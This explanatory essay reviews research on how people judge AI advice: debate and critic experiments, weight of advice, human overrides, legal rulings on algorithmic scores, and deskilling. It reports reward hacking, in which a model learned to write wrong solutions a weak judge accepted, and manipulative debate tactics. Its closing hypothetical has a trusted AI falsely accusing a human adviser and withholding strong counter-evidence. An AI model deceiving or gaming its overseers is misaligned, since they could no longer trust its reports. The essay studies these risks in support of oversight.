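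Proof checkers sometimes fail. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false proof from July 2026 that passed both Lean's official kernel and an outdated version of an independent one, because of two unrelated bugs that programmers have since fixed. The official guide to *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possible attempts to mislead deliberately, and using the strictest checks on them. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, says he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. The precaution is still sensible, because running several checkers is a small burden compared with the harm of believing a false theorem.

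A second AI system that approves the gate report offers much less protection, because it may share the first system's mistakes. It is more useful if it points out a specific possible error, such as a misread entry in the maintenance log, because the board can then look up the entry.

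## Do people judge better when AI advisors argue against each other?

A second AI system's agreement with the gate report adds little if the two systems make the same mistakes. The board could have them argue against each other instead. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less informed person or model, the debate judge, picks the winner.

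They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Suppose the first system says the gate is failing because it opens more slowly each month. The second replies the operators ran the motor at reduced power in the latest tests. The first then points to a line in the maintenance log showing that the motor ran at full power. The board couldn't have assessed the gate on its own, but it can read that line. If each system expects its opponent to catch any false claim, its best strategy is to make only claims it can defend.

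### What the theory promises

Chess shows why debate between AI advisors might help people judge better. If someone claims that White can force a win from a certain position, a judge checking the claim alone might have to follow billions of lines of play. In a debate, one side plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge only has to look at the final position to see whether White has checkmated Black. If both sides play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true, so the judge can reach the right verdict without knowing any strategy.

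*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of computational complexity. A computer can solve problems in the class P in a reasonable number of steps. Problems in PSPACE, which is almost certainly a much larger class, need only a reasonable amount of memory but may take an extremely long time to solve. In theory, a judge who can solve only problems in P could settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate of reasonable length.

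This result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never misreads the final position. Real AI systems make mistakes, and an argument about a gate rarely ends in anything as clear as checkmate. So researchers have to test whether debate helps actual judges.

### How the experiments work

Most later experiments adapted the procedure in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The judge sees a question about a science fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story itself. After the judge estimates how likely each answer is, two debaters who have read the story write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each statement can be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that the software marks as genuine. The judge comments or asks questions, revises the probabilities, and either stops or accepts a small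 penalty for another round.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one of the two answers and the judge questions it before deciding. They chose the consultant's side at random, so the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. It could write twice as much per round as a debater, which kept the total length equal.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used stories from the same collection but had AI systems do all the arguing. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in each study.

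| Who argued and who judged | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People argued, people judged (2023) | 84% | 74% | About 50% |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (2023) | 78% | 80% | About 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, people judged (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, GPT-4 Turbo judged (2024) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In a 2023 study, people judged better when two advisors debated than when a single consultant argued for one answer, but only if the advisors were human. GPT-4 seems to have argued for wrong answers too poorly for an opponent to make a difference. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time.

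Michael and colleagues also scored the judges' stated probabilities. A judge's score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer at the end and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Saying 50% and stopping at once scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, so they would have scored better there by stopping immediately. They were right at least 74% of the time in those conditions, but they lost a lot of points on wrong answers they had been sure of.

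Khan and colleagues provided the best early evidence for Irving's hope. They made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating up to sixteen versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This suggests that persuasiveness helps an honest debater more than a dishonest one, at least when an opponent can reply.

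### Hidden evidence explains much of the gain

Both studies gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read and a way to prove that their quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which it was right.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether debate also helps when judges can see all the evidence. Weaker AI models judged stronger ones on nine sets of questions, on subjects including maths, logic and science. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine. When the researchers hid a text from the judges, debate also helped them do better than guessing without the text, but no better than when they could read it. When nothing was hidden, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering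 the question alone.

One explanation is that debate mainly helps people find relevant facts, and does less to help them reason about facts they already have. If the advisor has read ten thousand pages of maintenance records, two opposing systems could still direct the board to the three pages that matter. The board should expect less help if everyone has already read those pages and the dispute is about what they imply for the gate.

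Kenton and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers train models mostly to answer questions rather than judge arguments. Experiments with human judges avoid that problem.

### When judges already have an opinion

Board members may have views about their own dam, whereas hardly anyone has an opinion about an obscure science fiction story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued one or both sides, with access to scientific sources.

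Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Sceptics improved with both methods, and for them the difference between the two was small enough to be chance.

The Brier scores, where lower is better, are less encouraging. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, while answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The probabilities judges gave were therefore only slightly more accurate than a constant 50% after a debate, and less accurate after a consultancy.

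In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. They collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. About half the judges in each condition began with a false belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

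Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and were then asked about the same claim. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Only the first change is statistically significant.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The debate group began below 50%, so it would have gained nearly nine points if the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing. The percentages correspond to 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. A simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about .25, so the groups' final accuracy may not really differ. The 95% confidence interval for the debate group's final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

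Carro and colleagues also pooled the verdicts of small groups of judges, giving more weight to confident members. The accuracy of these pooled verdicts rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the judges discuss the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Results were mixed for AI judges. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of these models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so a debate added little information and could lead them to abandon a right answer. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues had found that GPT-4o did about as well as people after debates, and better (78.5%) when told to imitate a particular person whose background was also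 given to the debaters.

### A real advisor isn't assigned to be wrong

Consultancy is an unusually bad form of advice because researchers make the consultant argue for a falsehood half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this setup to represent the worst that could happen if developers trained a system on the approval of people who couldn't tell true answers from false ones. The board's advisor may be much better, so a debate that beats consultancy might not beat the advisor.

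Rahman and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate how much this matters. They report separately what happened when the consultant argued for the truth and when it argued for a falsehood. Combining their figures, people ended up right about 84% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. If an advisor argued for the truth in a share *q* of cases, and people reacted to it in the same way, their accuracy would be

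$$0.84q + 0.37(1-q)$$

When *q* is about 0.7, this equals the 70.1% that people reached with debate. People would do better with a debate than with the advisor if the advisor were less reliable than that, and worse if it were more reliable. If the advisor were right 90% of the time, people using it would be right about 79% of the time, though they could have reached 90% by always agreeing with it.

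These are rough figures. People would probably trust an advisor more if they knew it was usually right. But an advisor's own mistakes may be more convincing than falsehoods that researchers tell it to defend, because people may be prone to the same mistakes.

A single fallible advisor can help people even without an opponent. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had participants answer hard questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant that had no assigned answer to defend. Participants did substantially better than either the assistant or people working alone.

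Kenton and colleagues also ran versions in which the AI system chose its own answer. With a single consultant, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong answers. When a second system argued against the choice, the judge accepted somewhat fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones. Adding an opponent protects the board when the advisor is wrong but makes the board doubt some good advice, so it is more useful when the advisor is often wrong or its mistakes are serious.

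### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a format closer to ordinary advice. One model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. Another copy of the same model, the critic, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions with only the proposer's arguments. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it considered wrong, and the judge could see the whole problem.

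The table shows the results for five pairs of models. The judges' score, macro-F1, weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score with a critic | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
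| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairs, where it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its objections. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often summarised the objections without testing them. The changes in those pairs, +1.4 and −0.2 points, could easily be due to chance.

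Elasky and colleagues are cautious about this pattern because it rests on only five pairs. In every pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt cut the first pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Even so, the result is more encouraging than those of the experiments in which opposing experts made mock jurors more sceptical but no more discerning. In the three successful pairs, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions while rejecting correct ones at about the same rate. A critic might, for example, point to an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can then work out what the program does with it.

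The critic's first statement produced almost all of the improvement. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second advocate for a solution didn't close the gap in the two pairs where the researchers tried it. If this holds for advice about gates, the board needs one good critique rather than a full debate.

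### Winning without being right

Debate can fail if judges reward qualities unrelated to truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a manipulative style. It wrote at greater length, used professional-sounding jargon, relied on a fallacy such as a false dilemma, or kept returning to facts it had stated at the start. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

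These styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Among people who read a manipulated debate and explained their decision in writing, 121 of 196 (62%) sided with the manipulative debater. Among everyone who read such a debate, about 59% did, compared with the 50% or so expected if the styles had made no difference. Only 30% could say afterwards which side had used one of these styles, and they were less likely than the others to have sided with it.

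Speaking order mattered even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Overall they were right only about half the time, even in debates without manipulation. The board could guard against the effect of speaking order by having half its members read the arguments in reverse. If the two halves disagreed, it would have reason to suspect that the order had influenced them.

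The study was designed to find a weakness, so its numbers probably overstate how often that weakness would matter in practice. Liu and colleagues told the models to use these styles, and they kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The study also used only four stories, so the difficulty of each one affects the results a lot. People named the culprit correctly 72% of the time in the easiest story and 29% in the hardest.

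Models may also learn such tactics without anyone telling them to. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. When the model trained alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers also trained it to criticise its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was then 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained alone and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers.

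But the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it soon won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, though they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated faults. The researchers think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like these. The board should therefore not assume that a critic is honest just because its job is to find mistakes.

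### Arguments too long to refute

A short critique is least useful when the argument is long and the mistake is hard to find. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a thousand plausible steps, one of which is wrong. An honest opponent may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false but have time to examine only fifty steps, which gives it a 5% chance of finding the mistake. If it doesn't, it can truthfully say only that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge learns almost nothing from the objection.

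An AI system may be able to construct a misleading argument that neither its opponent nor anyone else can refute in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated-argument problem. It undermines the comparison between debate and chess, where a perfect player always finds the winning reply.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits recent progress on this to prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2025. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each, so it doesn't have to know which one is false. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it disputes and says whether the probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can check.

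The method works only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in these probabilities, as it does in a chain of a thousand independent steps. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole chain is only about 37% likely to be right, but if each is 99.99% likely, the chain is about 90% likely. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely for steps in an engineering report. A report that gives several separate reasons for suspecting a fault is much easier to debate, because a slight error in one estimate doesn't overturn the conclusion.

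Michael and colleagues hope that judges will at least remain unsure when both sides' arguments are too complicated to follow. That would be the right response, but the judges in their study were overconfident when they felt most certain. If neither system can point to anything the board can check, the board should stay close to 32%, even if one side sounds much better.

### How far should a verdict move the board?

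Suppose an outside panel reads a debate about the gate and concludes that the gate is faulty. If the panel is equally good at recognising faulty and sound gates, the likelihood ratio of its verdict is its accuracy divided by its error rate. The table shows how far the board should then move from 32% if the panel is as accurate as the people in each experiment.

| What people judged | Accuracy after debate | Likelihood ratio | New chance of a fault |
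| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detective stories | About 51% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Little-known science and technology | 57.6% | 1.4 | 39% |
| COVID-19 claims | 70.1% | 2.3 | 52% |
| Hidden story, people arguing | 84% | 5.3 | 71% |
| Hidden story, AI systems arguing | 88% | 7.3 | 78% |

These figures likely overstate the benefit of debate. They are based on the assumption that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to whatever misled the first advisor. They also include the effect of what people already knew, which was considerable for COVID-19, where they were right 63.2% of the time before reading anything. An accuracy of 57.6% is clearly better than 41.3%, but it would be a poor basis for ordering an expensive repair or for leaving a gate alone before a flood.

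Only the hidden-story experiments would justify a large change, and their judges could rely on verified quotations. The board can recreate some of that advantage by making both systems cite specific log entries or photographs and having an employee look up each one.

A panel's confidence does not always show which verdicts to trust. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but 74% of the time in Carro and colleagues'. In the detective stories, people who gave their confidence as 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Confidence therefore seems most informative when the panel has genuine evidence to base it on.

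For most decisions, a single critique is probably a better use of the board's time than a full debate. If the board orders a system to argue that the gate is sound, its objection is slanted advice, and the mere fact that it objects shouldn't change the board's mind. But a critic that is free to agree can be informative even before anyone reads its reasons. Suppose the critic objects to 70% of the false alarms and 10% of the real faults among the gates the first advisor flags. Its objection would lower the chance of a fault from 32% to about 6%, and its agreement would raise it to about 59%.

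The board would have to measure those rates on old gates, and the rates would be worse if the critic tended to miss the same problems as the advisor. But if the critic objects that the latest test ran at half power, someone can check the motor records, and then it no longer matters how often the critic is right or whether anyone told it to object.

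## Do people give AI advice the right weight, and can they still reject it?

Even if the board works out how much weight a report deserves, its members may give it too little or too much. They may cling to their first impressions, or get so used to accepting reports that they no longer notice when they should reject one.

### Measuring the weight of advice

Psychologists usually study this with a short experiment. A participant estimates a quantity, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final answer. Suppose a board member expects the reservoir to rise by 80 centimetres in the next storm, the advisor predicts 120, and she settles on 96. Her weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that she moved:

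$$\frac{96 - 80}{120 - 80} = 0.4$$

She would have scored 0 by ignoring the advisor and 1 by adopting its figure.

If two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, each should give the other's estimate a weight of 0.5. In experiments, people usually give advice an average weight between 0.3 and 0.4. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) called this egocentric discounting, and *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviewed the research on it. People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people revise an advisor's reputation unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

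Discounting advice does more harm when the advisor is better. In the earlier reservoir example, the board's standard error was 10 centimetres and the advisor's was 4, so the best weight for the advice was 0.86. A weight of 0.4 would leave the board with an error of 6.2 centimetres, compared with 4 if it copied the advisor's figure.

The average weight also doesn't show how much people differ in the weight they give advice. For example, suppose people's own estimates and the advice have independent errors, each with a standard error of 10. If everyone moves halfway to the advice, the standard error falls to about 7. If half the people ignore the advice and the other half copy it, the average weight is still 0.5, but the standard error stays at 10.

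### Aversion and appreciation

Early research on advice from machines seemed to show that people trust it too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people forecast how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by airline passengers. Participants chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's results, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, generally even when they had seen it beat the human.

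In every condition of every experiment, participants would have earned more on average by choosing the model. In the airline task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model make mistakes reduced participants' confidence in it, but seeing humans make larger mistakes mostly didn't reduce their confidence in humans.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.

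The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also either preferred the model or had no clear preference before they saw any results. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lower it quickly when they see errors.

People can prefer an algorithm to a person and still give its advice too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one person, chosen at random from 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of only 0.34. If the algorithm averaged the estimates, and the participant was about as good as the other 314, the best weight was 314/315, or almost 1. This holds even if everyone tends to guess too high, because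 that tendency affects the participant's estimate and the algorithm's equally.

Experience can make the problem worse. Logg and colleagues also gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals heavily discounted the advice, whatever its source, and were less accurate than the public when it came from an algorithm.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Freedom to reject advice can therefore increase reliance on it, which helps only if the advice is good. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) cites an experiment in which giving people more freedom over the final decision led them to rely too much on an algorithm that performed badly.

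### Do people treat chatbots differently?

Fu and Hanaki ran an experiment at the University of Osaka in which students read news articles in Japanese and estimated what share of each one a human had written. GPT-2, an old language model, had written the rest. The students then revised their estimates after seeing advice from ChatGPT, using GPT-4, or from other students. In 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with new students and added advice from academic linguists.

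In the table, accuracy is 100% minus the average distance from the right answer in percentage points. The students' own first estimates were about 70% accurate.

| Source of advice | Sessions | Average weight of advice | Accuracy of the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other students | 2023–24 | 0.33 | 71.9% |
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 0.59 | 72.1% |
| Students from the earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.32 | 71.6% |
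| ChatGPT | 2025 | 0.51 | 72.2% |
| Linguists | 2025 | 0.55 | 69.2% |

ChatGPT's advice was hardly better than the students', but it got far more weight. This is source weight in a very pure form, because nobody gave any reasons. The linguists got slightly more weight than ChatGPT in 2025, although their answers were somewhat less accurate. (They weren't paid for accuracy and the students were, so Fu and Hanaki don't compare them.)

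Since the students and their advisors were about equally accurate, a weight of around 0.5 would have been sensible in every row, provided their errors were unrelated. By that standard, the students gave ChatGPT roughly the right weight and each other too little. But they may have weighted ChatGPT correctly by luck. A weight of 0.5 would have been far too low if ChatGPT had been much more accurate than the students, as an AI advisor often is today, and too high if it had been much less accurate.

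Students gave ChatGPT less weight in the second round than in the first. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI changed as people used it more, though students were also asked about those beliefs at a different point in the later sessions. They also cite a 2025 study of numerical estimates in which people did not generally rely on AI more than on their peers.

People can also like AI advice without following it, so how much they say they value an advisor is a poor measure of its influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to give to charity after talking to an AI system, talking to a person or receiving no advice. People preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but final donations did not differ between the three groups. Landes and colleagues found that a chatbot could shift people's judgments about invented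 dilemmas, but here real money was at stake.

### Does overriding help?

The freedom to reject advice improves accuracy only if people reject the incorrect advice. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. The model's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards, so the AI helped them, but they would have done better by copying its answers. Some participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the chat. They did better on questions that the model got wrong, but not clearly better overall.

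The second experiment gave people much more time. GPT-4 answered 48 questions, again with 75% accuracy, and 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each one online, or 16 hours per person. Their final answers were right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on whether the AI had also suggested what to look up. After their research they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

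Recchia and colleagues think that participants gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. The participants' research still helped somewhat, because they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. The board should avoid the same mistake when it checks the report. A claim that would be true whether or not the gate was faulty, such as the date of the last service, is easy to confirm but isn't evidence about the fault.

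Ten other people researched the same questions without any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers lowered accuracy, but the result makes it hard to argue that they helped.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better than the people, but it usually beat both when the people were better. Recchia and colleagues add that the average loss was no longer clear in studies from 2022 and 2023, and that the losses came in making decisions, while combinations did better at creating content.

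Bail judges have more at stake than these laboratory participants, and they have special knowledge. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant before trial. Comparing the judges' decisions with the algorithm's recommendations is difficult because nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. To address this, the researchers relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random.

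They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to overreact less to striking events. These judges were doing what Lackey recommends, which is to follow the authority except where you know something it doesn't, and most of the others seem to have thought they were doing so too.

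Simple arithmetic shows why overrides so often fail. Suppose an advisor is right on 90 of every 100 yes-or-no questions, and the board overrides it on 20. Even if those 20 include all ten of the advisor's mistakes, the board only breaks even, because it also rejects ten right answers. So anyone who overrides an advisor more than twice as often as it makes mistakes will be less accurate than the advisor. For an advisor that is right 99% of the time, the limit is two overrides per hundred questions.

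Accuracy isn't the only consideration. The board might accept that a gate is 99% likely to be sound and still repair it before a flood because of the 1% chance that it isn't. The board isn't really rejecting the advice, because it believes the report.

All the advisors in this research were weaker than today's. Dietvorst and Logg used simple statistical models and averages, the bail algorithm was also a statistical tool, and even GPT-4 is more than three years old, so the figures may be a poor guide to how people would do with a current system. People should override a more accurate advisor less often, though, and its remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment in which Bowman's participants beat their unreliable assistant. They concluded that the participants had probably benefited from knowing things the assistant didn't, an advantage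 that shrinks as models learn more.

### When optional advice decides the outcome

People who rarely reject an advisor's answers may be free to do so only in theory. Courts and lawmakers have started to address this problem, mostly for scores that predict how someone will behave.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the scores properly because the program's maker kept its method secret.

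The court let judges keep using the scores, with limits. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and has to give other reasons that justify the sentence. Any report containing the scores must also carry written warnings that the company does not disclose how it calculates them, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population at the time of the ruling, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk.

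The warnings are accurate, but a judge learns from them only to be careful, not how much to discount the score. A judge who reads "high risk" followed by several caveats may still remember mainly the rating. The judge who sentenced Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the court accepted this. Nobody, including the judge, can test this claim. The U.S. Supreme Court's passing references to agencies' long-held views raise the same difficulty.

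In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a woman who had been refused a loan and wanted to know how she had been scored by SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. European data protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

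The Court treated the score as a decision so that people could hold the agency that calculated it responsible. The judges worried that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency, which hadn't refused the loan, would have no duty to explain it.

The *SCHUFA* test depends on how strongly a decision-maker draws on the score, not on whether the score deserves that influence. A bank that carefully studied SCHUFA's record and concluded that it should nearly always follow the score would draw on it just as strongly as one that never thought about it. That makes sense for a law that protects people's right to challenge decisions about them, but it means we can't use the test to tell whether a decision-maker is relying on advice too much.

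Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses that question more directly by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which can lead people to accept an answer they have the power to reject.

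### Can people do what these rules expect?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people behave. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Worse, he thinks, the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors blame the people doing the overseeing. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then let the public review its case.

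His criticism came before Article 14 took its final form, but Recchia and colleagues' experiments support it. Their participants knew that the AI was sometimes wrong and had time, money and the internet to help them find its mistakes. They still grew more confident in its wrong answers, so awareness of over-reliance is evidently not enough to prevent it.

Green's argument is weaker as a case against human oversight in general. The best bail judges show that some people can improve on an algorithm, and a person may also notice when a system has broken down completely, which is easier than spotting a subtle mistake. Oversight also has purposes besides accuracy, such as giving the person affected someone to appeal to. But Green is right that those who rely on human oversight should have to show that it works. For example, a utility that tells its regulator that the board reviews every AI report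 should be able to show that the board has caught some bad ones.

People may also become less able to catch AI's mistakes. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

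This was not a randomised experiment, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop, such as a heavier workload or healthier patients. Such explanations are more plausible because, even when the doctors used AI after its introduction, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is also below the rate before AI was introduced. AI assistance usually raises detection, so patients or working conditions had probably changed as well. The study is a reason to watch for loss of skill, but it doesn't establish how large the loss was.

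If the loss is real, it can compound. In the reservoir example, the best weight for the board's own estimate was about 14%. If the board gets out of practice and its standard error doubles, that weight falls to about 4%. The board is then right to rely more on the advisor, but doing so gives the board even less practice. Each step is reasonable, but the board may end up unable to notice when the advisor is wrong.

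A simple precaution is to write down an estimate before seeing the advice, as participants do in the standard experiment. This keeps people in practice and gives them a record of how good their own judgment is. It may also improve decisions. Fu and Hanaki's review cites a 2025 study in which doctors did best when they saw the AI's advice after making their own initial diagnosis, and worst when they had no AI advice.

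### Using a good record to mislead

In the cases so far, the advisor's mistakes have been honest or the result of poor training. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers an AI that deliberately uses the trust it has earned. In its example, a busy politician has received excellent advice from her AI for years. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI falsely tells her that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her.

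She does not simply take the AI's word. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often absent, and a think tank's report criticises his past recommendations. But the same AI helped to write the report and influences what her staff see. When she asks it for opposing evidence, it gives her the weakest arguments it can find. She has every reason to believe the claim, and no particular reason to check it more carefully than the hundreds of surprising claims that turned out to be true.

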